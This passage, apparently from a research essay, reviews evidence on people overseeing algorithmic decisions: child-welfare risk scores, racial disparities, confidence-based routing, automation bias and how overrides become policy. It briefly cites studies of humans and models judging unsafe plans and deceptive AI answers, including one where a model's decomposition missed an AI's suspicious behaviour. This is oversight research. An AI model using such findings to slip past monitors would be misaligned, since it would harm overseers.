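The Northampton result is harder to interpret as a benefit to children. A child in foster care is no longer at home, so neighbors and teachers may have less to report about the family even if the placement was unnecessary. In Colorado, Grimon and Mills found that injuries fell without a clear change in later reports, so reports and injuries need not change together. Both trials tested whether seeing a score helps. Neither put a randomly chosen half of workers' overrides into effect, so they did not test the overrides themselves.

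Caseworkers elsewhere also paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range, according to an analysis of transcripts of their discussions (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026, *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*).

The effects of showing staff the score may not last, however. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical problem hid scores from staff in afternoon meetings but not in morning ones. They analyzed about 130,000 person-referral pairs from 2020 to 2023. Access to the score made no difference to investigations of higher-risk referrals. It modestly reduced investigations of low-risk ones, but that effect faded over time.

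### Racial disparities

Black families in the United States are more likely than white families to face an investigation. Critics of risk scores fear that a program trained on past decisions will repeat or increase the difference. Fogliato and colleagues compared Allegheny workers' decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated the same number of referrals in order of their displayed scores:

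| Who decides | Referrals with a Black child | Other referrals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Displayed score alone | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

Workers with the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the score alone would have, because they also considered other facts. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that workers followed the score more closely for one race than for another.

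The table shows no change in the gap after the tool arrived, but Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap shrank. They analyzed 79,725 referrals from 2010 to 2019, over three times as many as the earlier study, which covered only the tool's first 17 months. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, or 31%. The gap in the share of referrals that led to a child's removal within three months shrank by about 1.7 points, or 48%, although this estimate is less certain.

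The gap in investigations changed most among families with scores of 18 to 20, where it fell by 6 points. The county investigates most of these families by default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to make an exception. Across all referrals, the gap fell sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, but the reduction among high-scoring families lasted. The default rule may have helped it last, because it leaves workers less room to treat similar families differently.

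Investigations of high-scoring families increased for both races, but more for white families. NCCPR objects to reducing disparities this way. It argues that because needless investigations do harm, agencies should treat Black families more like white families, not the reverse. So it matters whether the extra investigations were needless.

Rittenhouse and colleagues measured both missed cases and needless investigations. They counted a decision not to investigate as a missed case if a child entered foster care within six months. Missed cases fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals for white families and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black families. The share of referrals that led to an investigation but no confirmed allegation fell by 18% for both groups. These figures suggest that the tool did not narrow the gap just by spreading needless investigations more evenly. But they rely on the agency's own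 findings and removals, which may be biased.

In the Colorado trial, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average risk than other children with similar scores. Teams with the score investigated both groups at about the same rate. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in the comparison had as few as 23. The gaps in later harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink by at least half, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper had reported a highly significant result for these changes, an error that Grimon and Mills traced to a problem with a software command.

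Following the score alone would have led to more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than the Colorado teams carried out, whether or not they had the score. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton, but Haim and Vaithianathan review research in which risk tools increased investigations of poorer families in some counties and reduced disparities in others.

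### Why the courtroom results were different

The bail and child-protection studies partly answer different questions. In the mid-Atlantic city, researchers compared judges' decisions with the tool's and found that most judges did worse than the tool. The randomized trials in child protection compared staff who had a score with staff who did not. A judge might decide better with a score than without one and still do worse than the score alone. The closest courtroom equivalent to the child-protection trials is the Dane County trial, where access to a score changed some decisions but had no clear effect on the results. The Colorado tool seems to have been more informative than Dane County's, which might explain why it helped more.

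Child-protection workers also have information that the score lacks and that is central to the decision. They hear from the caller what has just happened to the child, while the score summarizes the family's history. Two families with the same history get the same score even if one caller reports a dirty kitchen and the other a burn. The designers of the Colorado tool deliberately restricted it to the family's history, and Grimon and Mills suggest that this helped staff understand what they could add. The mid-Atlantic judges had less chance to learn anything that the score left out.

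This advantage may shrink as software becomes able to read the caller's account. *Making Accurate Judgements in Child Welfare* (2026) compared ChatGPT with 581 social workers on 12 real but anonymous referrals. Both gave probabilities for what would happen next, and the researchers scored them by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. ChatGPT did better than the average social worker on 11 of the 12 referrals, although the difference was not statistically significant. Twelve referrals are too few to show which is more accurate, but software can clearly now use the account too.

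Discussion may also help. The Colorado teams had several people who could notice an overlooked detail or question a hasty conclusion, and a quarter of their discussions lasted at least 15 minutes, while most of the bail hearings took less than five. Grimon and Mills could not detect a larger reduction in harm with bigger teams, but nearly all the teams had four to six members, so team size varied little. In Allegheny County, individual workers made the initial decisions and still noticed many of the understated risks, so team discussion is not essential, at least for catching errors in a family's records.

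The most important difference may be what the score predicts. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool predicted the same risk the judge had to assess. The Colorado score predicted placement in foster care, but the team had to judge whether an investigation would help. Suppose one child scores 20, a 48% chance of placement, but an investigator visited last week and the family is already getting help. Another scores 15, a 14% chance, and the caller reports that a violent relative has just moved in. The first child is at higher risk, but a visit might do more for the second. In the trial, 30% of the children with the highest score had had an investigation in the previous year.

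The law can also require a decision that differs from what the score suggests. A child with a long history of referrals may score 20, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not meet the state's definition of abuse or neglect. If a caller clearly describes sexual abuse, the agency must investigate, even though a child with no history may have a low score. Haim and Vaithianathan note that the score in their county does not fully match the legal standard because it leaves out the facts of the current referral.

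A worker who departs from the score in these cases is deciding whether to send an investigator, not revising the boundary of "high risk", and she may fully accept the program's estimate of the risk. To automate her decision, an agency would need a program that predicts how much a visit would help each child. Past records are a poor basis for that prediction because workers chose which families to visit, often for reasons that the records do not contain.

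## Whether anyone can tell which cases are new

The child-protection teams discussed each referral, whatever its score, but an office that automates most of its decisions has to choose which cases a person will see. In the earlier example, the caseworker saw all ten novel claims among the 1,000, noticed that five were new, and decided four of those correctly. If the office's software refers only three of the ten to her, and she notices new claims and decides them correctly at the same rates, she will get 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 of them right on average.

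Engineers usually choose which cases to refer to a person based on the program's confidence, how unusual the inputs are, or a prediction of whether the person or the program will decide better.

### Confidence thresholds

The simplest method refers a case to a person when the program's confidence falls below a threshold. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, set theirs roughly as follows:

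1. Collect cases with known answers, and record the program's answer, its confidence and a person's answer for each.
2. Calibrate the confidence figures, which means replacing each one with the share of answers at that level that were right. If the program is right in only 70% of the cases to which it gives 90%, then 90% becomes 70%.
3. Try every threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, using the program's answer at or above the threshold and the person's answer below it.
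4. Keep the threshold that produces the most right answers, and apply it to new cases.

A threshold would not refer the two strangers in the shelter, and calibration may make things worse. Calibration replaces the program's confidence score with how often the program was right at that score in the past. The strangers scored 82%, and nearly all past claims with that score came from real couples. If 95% of them did, calibration would raise the strangers' score to 95%.

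The confidence figure depends on how far a case lies from the boundary, so it can rise as cases become stranger. Suppose the program added 1 to the score for each shared bill, instead of recording only whether there were any. Couples in the training data share between one and four bills. Two monks whose monastery pays twelve bills for all its residents would score 2 + 12 − 1.5 = 12.5, a probability of over 99.99%, which would be the highest in the caseload even though their claim is the strangest.

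Well-calibrated confidence scores can still be useless for deciding which cases to refer to a person. A program that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Separating them requires scores with a high AUC, meaning that right answers usually get higher scores than wrong ones. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, every confidence measure had an AUC of about 0.50 on the questions about detecting deception, which is no better than chance.

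Some systems avoid referral by giving the person a short list of possible answers for every case. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (Paat and Shen, 2025) describes a version in which a program scores each label as 1 minus its probability. The program then finds a cut-off that the right label scored at or below in, say, 90% of past cases, and lists every label that scores at or below it. With a cut-off of 0.7, the flatmates with separate bills get both labels, because "couple" scores 0.38 and "single" 0.62. The strangers in the shelter get only "couple", because it scores 0.18 and "single" scores 0.82. Experts must choose from the list, so a caseworker who knew the strangers were single could not record it. The 90% guarantee is an average over cases like the past ones, and a program can meet it while getting every shelter claim wrong.

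### Unfamiliar inputs

Novelty detection compares a case with the training data rather than with the boundary. A simple detector measures the distance between a new case and the most similar past cases, and refers the new case if that distance is greater than it is for almost any past case. It would catch the monks, since nobody in the data shares twelve bills, but miss the strangers, whose inputs match those of thousands of married couples.

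The detector would also catch the strangers if it used the number of adults registered at each address. Nobody would have to think of shelters in advance, because a head count would pick out shelters, monasteries and barracks. But it would also refer the easy claim of a married couple who live in staff quarters at a large hotel.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* makes a similar point about whole populations, observing that only some changes in the data make a program less accurate. Its method looks for disagreement between models. An earlier paper, *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), trains classifiers to agree on the training data and disagree on new data. If they can do both, the past cases do not determine the answers to the new ones. An office can use these methods to detect that its caseload has changed and its program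 needs retraining, but they don't identify which claim a caseworker should hold.

### Learning to defer

Engineers can also use a method called learning to defer, in which they train a model, the router, to send each case to either the program or a person, depending on which it predicts is more likely to be right. Unlike a confidence threshold, this method takes people's weaknesses into account. Referring a case that is hard for the program helps little if people find it even harder.

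Such training needs data that agencies seldom have. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) list two requirements that are often unfeasible: human predictions for every case, and correct labels that don't come from the same people. In a benefits office, the "correct" label in the file is often the caseworker's own decision, so a router trained on those files would learn that caseworkers are never wrong.

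The router also relies only on past cases. Suppose the program has been right on 95% of claims with a shared address and shared bills, and caseworkers on 90%. The router will then leave the shelter claim to the program. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) acknowledges that a system can't reliably route cases when new data differ from the training data, and proposes detecting unfamiliar cases and sending them to people. Sending them to people is a sensible default only if people handle unfamiliar cases better than the program does.

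### How much perfect routing could add

Two experiments from 2026 measured how much could be gained by routing each case to the right decision-maker. Xu and colleagues gave 1,886 questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, and to more than 420 members of the public. The questions tested knowledge, reading of long documents and detection of deception. The researchers left one set of questions out of the routing tests because the model had answered almost all of them correctly.

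On the remaining 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of the people who responded to each question was right 49.9% of the time. The best combination of the two reached 69.3%, a gain of about four questions, which is far too few to rule out chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of all questions, so even a perfect method of choosing between them on each question could have added about nine percentage points at most.

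The researchers also looked separately at the questions on which the model's confidence was lowest. The model scored 37.7% on these and people without help scored 28.4%, which reduced the model's lead from 19 points to 9. Low confidence mostly picked out questions that were hard for everyone. But a perfect router would have scored 53.3% on them, so people knew some answers that the model didn't.

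Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, found more to gain. Their 3,957 questions resemble the work of overseeing AI systems, such as recognizing an unsafe plan or a deceptive answer. They compared the most common answer among three people with that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
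| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Sonnet alone scored 65.3% and people alone 62.5%. A perfect router would have scored 78.0%, failing only where both were wrong. The router's choice matters only in the 28.2% of questions that one side got right and the other wrong. If it chooses correctly in a share q of these, its accuracy is

49.8% + q × 28.2%

Always choosing Sonnet makes q about 55%, so a router is only useful if it gets q below that. Choosing by coin toss would be worse, at 63.9%.

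The routers that Shi and colleagues tried seldom did better than the more accurate single source, human or model. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing, their accuracy averaged 0.3 points lower than that source's, even when the researchers picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results. Sonnet's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.73, and agreement among the three people did the same for theirs with an AUC of 0.64. Both measures do better than chance, but not well enough to show reliably whether to believe Sonnet or the people when they disagree.

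The gap between 65.3% and 78.0% is large partly because the researchers selected datasets on which a screening model had scored below 70%. An office whose program classifies 99% of claims correctly can gain at most one percentage point, although the 1% it gets wrong may include every novel claim.

A second program would be a poor substitute for the person. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) reviews research finding that combinations gain mainly from differences in information and errors, not from overall accuracy alone. Sonnet's errors correlated more with those of Google's Gemini (0.60) than the models' errors did with people's (0.41).

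### When the topic changes

A router also relies on people and programs continuing to make the same kinds of mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, studied this using forecasts. In their model, a person makes a forecast, sees a program's forecast, and must decide how far to adjust her own without knowing how accurate the program is on this kind of question. If her errors and the program's tend to go in opposite directions, and the program is at least somewhat informative, there is a cautious adjustment that is sure to improve her average accuracy. If their errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only if

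γ < δ × n

Here γ is the largest plausible covariance between the official's errors and the program's. Covariance measures how strongly two quantities vary together. δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the program's forecast and the truth, and n is the share of the variance in the official's forecasts that is noise. If δ is 0.5 and 40% of the variance is noise, γ must be below 0.2. For a better forecaster with 10% noise, γ must be below 0.05. A skilled official can therefore count on a gain only if her errors hardly overlap with the program's.

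In practice, people's and models' errors often overlap. On ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, GPT-5's errors and expert forecasters' errors had a correlation of 0.96. When people and GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 survey experiments, the correlation between their errors was 0.22. Byun and Wilder tried to make the models' errors less like people's by changing the instructions, for example by asking for contrarian forecasts. Only one of their 12 attempts made the correlation negative.

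They also tested whether a formula for combining the two forecasts still works on a new topic. For each topic, they compared the errors of a formula fitted to all the other topics with those of one fitted to the topic itself. The formula from the other topics did about as well for experiments on framing and gender norms, but its squared error was more than six times as large for immigration attitudes and for race and ethnicity. It did better for questions about prices, perhaps because it was fitted to more data.

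Nothing reliably showed in advance which topics would cause trouble. Byun and Wilder checked how closely the two sets of forecasts moved together, which anyone can measure before the outcomes are known. Large changes in this relationship sometimes accompanied changes in accuracy on ForecastBench, but not consistently in the survey experiments. The figures for single topics are rough because the 43 experiments cover ten topics, with only a few experiments for each. An office that has just received its first shelter claims has even less evidence.

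### What people notice when a case reaches them

When a program refers a case to a person, it often attaches its own answer, which can make its mistakes harder to catch. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants saw Sonnet's three most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, participants without this list were right 36.7% of the time, and those with it 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the list. Overall accuracy was nearly the same (62.5% without the list and 61.7% with it), so an office that tracked only the total would not notice that people with the list did worse on the questions that Sonnet got wrong. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison does not establish that the list caused the difference.

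The same problem appears in one of the best-known successes of human-AI teams. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues reported that people with AI advice beat both people alone and the AI alone at judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school admission test. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reanalyzes the results and finds that on all 23 items the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The teams still did better overall because the advice helped on the items the AI got right, which were more numerous. They achieved between 21% and 38% of the gain available from always choosing correctly between their own judgment and the AI's.

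Telling people that a recommendation is doubtful may not be enough to stop them from following it. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), people followed wrong recommendations on tasks they usually performed correctly, even when informed that the system was not confident. The system's overall accuracy is not a safe guide either. He, Bharos and Gadiraju point out in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that an accuracy figure from one dataset becomes unreliable when new data differ from the training data.

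Xu and colleagues had a model split each question into smaller ones, answer those it was confident about and leave the rest to people. This helped with factual searches and long texts but not with any of the three deception datasets. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced smaller questions about gardening but none about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Similarly, a caseworker asked only whether two claimants share a registered address and a utility account will answer yes to both, and may never learn that they live in a shelter.

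### Whether people gain ground on unfamiliar cases

Whether combining people and AI helps depends largely on which is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarizes a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. If people are better at unfamiliar cases, an office should refer those cases to people even when its program is better on average.

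Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) argued in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* that earlier experiments had favored the AI by testing it on cases from the same pool as its training data. They trained a simple program on defendants aged 25 or over to predict who would miss court or be arrested again before trial, then tested it on younger defendants as well. They ran similar tests with a second set of defendants and with online biographies, training the program to identify professions from longer biographies and then testing it on shorter ones. Accuracy on the unfamiliar cases fell by about 10 percentage points for defendants and 7 for biographies.

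Online workers then judged both kinds of case with the program's help. On familiar cases, they tended to do worse than the program alone in all three datasets. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, and when judging defendants they occasionally did slightly better than the program. They were less likely to accept the program's wrong answers about younger defendants than about older ones. But with biographies, they agreed with the program more often on the unfamiliar cases.

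People therefore did better relative to the program, but largely because the program got worse. The younger defendants were also new only to the program, since people already knew that some defendants are 19, whereas the shelter claim is new to the caseworker too. In the image tests described earlier, people once had a clear advantage on unfamiliar pictures, but the best programs have caught up on several tasks.

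People may also fail to treat unfamiliar cases differently enough. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues had participants adjust an algorithm's predictions. Participants who saw both ordinary and unusual cases adjusted the two kinds too similarly, when they should have made larger adjustments to cases unlike the training data. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only one kind. A warning on unusual cases reduced the error by 35%, and combining it with a label endorsing ordinary cases reduced it by 49%. But the warning appears only if the inputs are unusual, so it would appear on the monks' claim and not on the strangers'.

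People can be as confidently wrong as programs. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) cite evidence that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them when they feel sure, and then ignore it when they need it. Their system switches between a model trained to agree with people where they feel sure and one trained to be accurate where they don't. It raised team accuracy by up to 9% over a standard AI, although the researchers simulated how far people would rely on the advice. Such a system could make matters worse in the shelter case, because if a caseworker feels sure that two people with one address and one utility account are a couple, the first model will agree with her.

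### Checking confident decisions

Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgment before showing them the AI's advice. They want researchers to test this on cases where a model is confident but wrong, because a system that refers cases to people based on the model's confidence may never show them these cases.

An office could look for such errors by having caseworkers decide a random share of the claims the program was confident about, without seeing its answer. Suppose it checks 5% of claims this way, and a caseworker recognizes the problem in half of the shelter claims she sees. Each shelter claim then has a 2.5% chance of revealing the problem. The chance that someone has noticed it is 22% after ten shelter claims (1 − 0.975^10) and 92% after a hundred. One discovery could be enough for the office to revise the boundary for everyone in the shelter, but on average the first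 would come only with the 40th shelter claim.

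## How rules, incentives and appeals shape revision

A caseworker who notices the shelter problem must still be willing to decide against the program, and her office must turn her decision into a rule that her colleagues follow. Both depend partly on things outside her control, such as who gets the blame for a mistake and whether anyone reads her reasons.

### Trusting a program too much or too little

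*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias, which is following a program despite evidence that it is wrong. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when a caseworker cuts the strangers' benefits because the program returned "couple". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the program raised no alert, as when the caseworker never opens a file that was not flagged.

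Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust one's own judgment over a program's advice even when there is evidence that the program is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. Research reviewed in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) suggests that aversion is often stronger among experts in the relevant field.

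The same person can show both automation bias and aversion. A manager who tells caseworkers to trust the program less may reduce the bias but increase the aversion, without making anyone better at recognizing a wrong output. An accurate program can make wrong outputs harder to recognize. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A caseworker who has just seen 500 correct results has little reason to look closely at the shelter claim.

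Training might help. Kahn and colleagues had 236 cadets at the US Military Academy identify targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets relied on the advice more appropriately than a similar sample of 702 members of the public in nine countries. But the cadets volunteered for the survey and differ from the public in more than their training, so the comparison can't show that training made the difference. Green cites earlier studies in which training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

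### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Of the 41 policy documents Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasize human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches depend on abilities that people mostly lack.

An agency can escape the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve every output. Giving people discretion over the decision is a stronger requirement, but Green cites evidence that they typically use it badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. None of the policies defines "meaningful" input. They suggest that the official should understand the program and consider all the relevant information, but in several experiments explanations led people to trust wrong outputs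 more.

Green's other objection is that oversight makes bad programs easier to adopt and shifts the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible than the detective who used it.

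He proposes that agencies justify a program before they use it. An agency would first write a report on whether the decision suits an algorithm and whether this algorithm is reliable enough. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can do so, from experiments first with laypeople and then with practitioners. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments already need the council's approval for surveillance technology. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used the program.

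One objection is that the evidence is less one-sided than Green suggests. He mentions the Allegheny County workers who caught many wrong scores, but treats them as an exception. The later Colorado trial, in which teams with a score probably protected children better than teams without one, also counts against general pessimism about people working with algorithms. Green could accept both results, since he asks agencies for this kind of evidence. But they suggest that his default assumption, that oversight will fail unless an agency proves otherwise, may be too strong where staff have good information of their own.

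His remedy faces a harder problem, because nobody can test staff on cases that haven't been thought of. Experiments that include no shelter claims will not show whether caseworkers would notice one. Public approval also comes before the first novel case. If every later change needed another hearing, the shelter's residents might wait a year for one sentence to be added to the policy.

Still, Green's argument supports revising the boundary rather than repeatedly overriding the program. He says that if a program ignores something that matters to a decision, the agency should change the program or stop using it rather than rely on staff to correct it case by case. The agency would then need a way to learn what the program ignores, and caseworkers' disagreements with the program are an obvious source.

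### Who gets the blame

Officials may also follow a recommendation because it protects them. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in bail decisions in Kentucky. Judges set bail by telephone, and a court employee could tell them whether a defendant's computed risk was low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, which makes the effect of the recommendation itself unusually easy to examine.

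The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they could already learn the risk level, which suggests that recommendations do more than inform judges about risk. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to pay rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, compared with high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. Part of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the risk level, since the law also made them consider it. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the other 20%, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% among marginal cases, those just below the line between moderate and high risk.

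Albright explains this with a model of blame. Let p be the chance that a defendant released without money bail misses court or gets arrested again, and B the blame the judge would then face. Let q be the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, and D the cost to the judge of detaining someone. The judge demands money if pB is greater than qD, or in other words if

p > qD / B

Suppose q is 0.5, D is 1 and B is 5. The judge will demand money from anyone whose risk is above 10%. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature, so that B falls to 2.5, the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% risk is now released without paying, although the judge's estimate of his risk hasn't changed.

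The results fit this model, but Albright did not observe blame directly. Judges may have complied because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or because an override now required a reason. A few words such as "flight risk" were enough, so the effort of giving a reason is unlikely to explain such a large effect alone.

In the benefits office, this incentive would discourage revision. If the caseworker records the two strangers as single and they turn out to be a couple, she will have to explain why she ignored the program, but if she accepts "couple" and they lose money unfairly, she can blame the software. A written rule about shelters would remove her personal risk, so many caseworkers who would never make the exception themselves would probably apply it readily once it became policy.

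Fear of blame can also cause overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around pretrial services in the United States, most of them in Virginia. Pretrial officers there interview defendants in jail, calculate a risk score and send the court a recommendation. One officer said he opposed release for people charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, because "I don't want it to come back on me". He preferred to let the judge overrule him. Another agency printed a disclaimer on its reports that the tool's recommendations did not reflect its staff's opinions.

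Other officers had better reasons. One described a case in which the tool recommended releasing a defendant charged with arson who had no criminal record. The officer considered the situation abnormal because there was so little information, and would recommend release only with a plan involving local support services. That response to an unfamiliar case is sensible, but a count of overrides would not distinguish it from the rape cases.

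### Changing the inputs

Officials who cannot easily override a result can often change the information used to produce it. Virginia requires a written justification for an override and tells officers not to override more than 15% of recommendations. Officers can get around the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances to the court without formally overriding the recommendation. One officer told Riley that when a defendant was close to the cutoff, he would change the answers about employment and drug use to see whether the recommendation changed. He sometimes kept the more favorable answer if he thought it was legitimate.

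A formal override records the officer's name and reasons, while an altered answer looks like a fact about the defendant. A state that limits overrides may therefore record fewer of them and know less about how its officers decide. Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues (2020) expect something like this in *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems*. They draw on the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a French industrial monopoly with strict rules for nearly everything except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained considerable power over the factories. By analogy, strict rules around a program move discretion to whatever the rules leave uncertain, such as what counts as having a job.

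*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* describes a more sympathetic example, a child-welfare agency where researchers observed 80 team meetings over two years and interviewed 20 staff members. Caseworkers scored each foster child on a 104-item questionnaire, originally designed to help people discuss the child's needs. An algorithm then used the scores to recommend mental health services and a level of foster care, and to calculate the foster parents' pay.

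The questionnaire covered behavior in the previous 30 days. One child became severely ill around the holidays every year, and a foster parent had to stop working to provide care. The form had no place for a predictable problem, so staff raised the scores in advance. They also raised scores to keep children in stable homes, because the standard payment was low and fell further when a child improved. When residential centers were full, they adjusted scores to fit an available but less suitable place.

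The researchers call this "repair work", since caseworkers were fixing what the algorithm had disrupted. It can help a child, but it doesn't revise the boundary. The form will still leave out next year's holidays, so somebody will have to alter the scores again. New caseworkers learned from experienced ones how to do this without attracting attention, so the practice spread while the official rule stayed the same. Some foster parents also pressed for higher scores just to get more money. The study cannot show how often either happened, or whether the altered scores led to better care overall.

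Altered inputs also corrupt the evidence the agency would need for a proper revision. These records show some children as ill in months when they were well, and make a child's needs appear to depend on which beds are free, so an algorithm retrained on them would reproduce those errors.

### Who gets the unusual case

The way an office distributes work also influences its decisions. In 2023 Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested an algorithm that assigned cases against companies to legal analysts. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports the results for 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. The agency randomly chose which analysts got cases from the algorithm, which balanced workloads and gave priority to cases close to their legal deadline. Managers assigned cases to the other analysts as usual.

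Analysts finished 44% of the managers' cases by the end of the year and 38% of the algorithm's. After adjusting for differences between the analysts and cases, the researchers estimate that the algorithm reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. A test based on reshuffling the assignments gave a p-value of 0.07, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. Fines and appeals did not clearly differ between the two sets of cases.

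The managers seem to have done better because they knew their staff. Under their assignments, experienced analysts were about 15 percentage points more likely than others to receive a complex case, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. Most of the algorithm's disadvantage came from complex cases. However, the managers had fewer analysts than usual to consider during the trial, which may have improved their choices. A better algorithm could also take experience into account.

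The trial tested who should handle a case, not how to classify it, so it is only indirect evidence about revision. But the choice of caseworker may affect whether anyone notices the shelter problem. A manager who remembers that one caseworker used to work in a shelter can send her the claim, but only if someone has noticed that it is unusual. Software that only equalizes caseloads will send it to whoever has the fewest files.

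The Peruvian agency also gave analysts suggested completion dates for some cases, which it selected partly at random. The dates raised the share of cases completed on time by about 4 percentage points, mainly among cases that managers had assigned. This result is also only marginally significant, but it suggests an office can sometimes benefit from an algorithm's information while managers still assign the cases.

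### From an exception to a rule

Suppose the caseworker does override the result for the two strangers. Her decision could become a new boundary as follows:

1. She writes down why the usual rule doesn't fit. The address is a shelter, and its residents do not choose whom they live with.
2. The office puts her decision where colleagues can find it, and asks them to follow it in similar claims or explain why they did not.
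3. A claimant who gets a different answer appeals, and the reviewer confirms, narrows or rejects her reason.
4. A manager adds the result to the written policy.
5. Engineers add a field for shelters to the program and retrain it.

The reason given for an override matters more than the override. A note such as "not a couple" settles only one claim, and the next judge learns almost nothing from a phrase like "flight risk". A reason that mentions the shelter applies to every resident, and colleagues can dispute it. When a husband and wife move in together, a reviewer can see that the reason does not cover them and limit the precedent to people who did not arrive as a couple. Courts develop rules this way, as Hart described.

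Retraining without the explanation would achieve very little, because the program still couldn't distinguish the strangers from a married couple. Somebody has to read the explanation to know which field is missing. Software that retrieves decided cases can apply a precedent without retraining, but it also needs a description that includes the shelter.

Appeals are a limited source of revisions because only people who lost file them. Green found that 12 of the policies he surveyed give people a right to human review after a fully automated decision, but he thinks this right protects them poorly. Many people don't know about it or can't afford to use it, and those who do use it may wait a long time while the harm continues.

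Appeals, like complaints, would also tend to narrow the definition of "couple" over time, because couples who wrongly receive the single rate don't contest it. Reviewers could correct for this by also checking a random sample of decisions that favored the claimant.

A successful appeal may change nothing for anyone else. If the reviewer restores the strangers' benefits and does nothing more, someone more senior has only overridden one decision. In Lipsky's example, Veterans Administration doctors stretched the admissions rule before the agency changed it. This shows that a practice can become official policy without appeals or written precedent, but patients at a hospital with stricter doctors would have missed out in the meantime.

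### Equal treatment and shared precedent

When officials revise a category separately, they can classify people in the same situation differently. One pretrial officer told Riley that a defendant counted as employed with 20 hours of work a week, including informal work. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and did not count odd jobs. Each definition is defensible, but a defendant who works 25 hours a week could get a different score depending on which officer came to the jail.

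Suppose ten caseworkers each handle ten pairs of strangers from the shelter, and four of the caseworkers decide on their own to treat the people in their pairs as single. Forty pairs get the right answer, where the program alone would have got all 100 wrong. But two pairs picked at random have a 48% chance of getting different answers.

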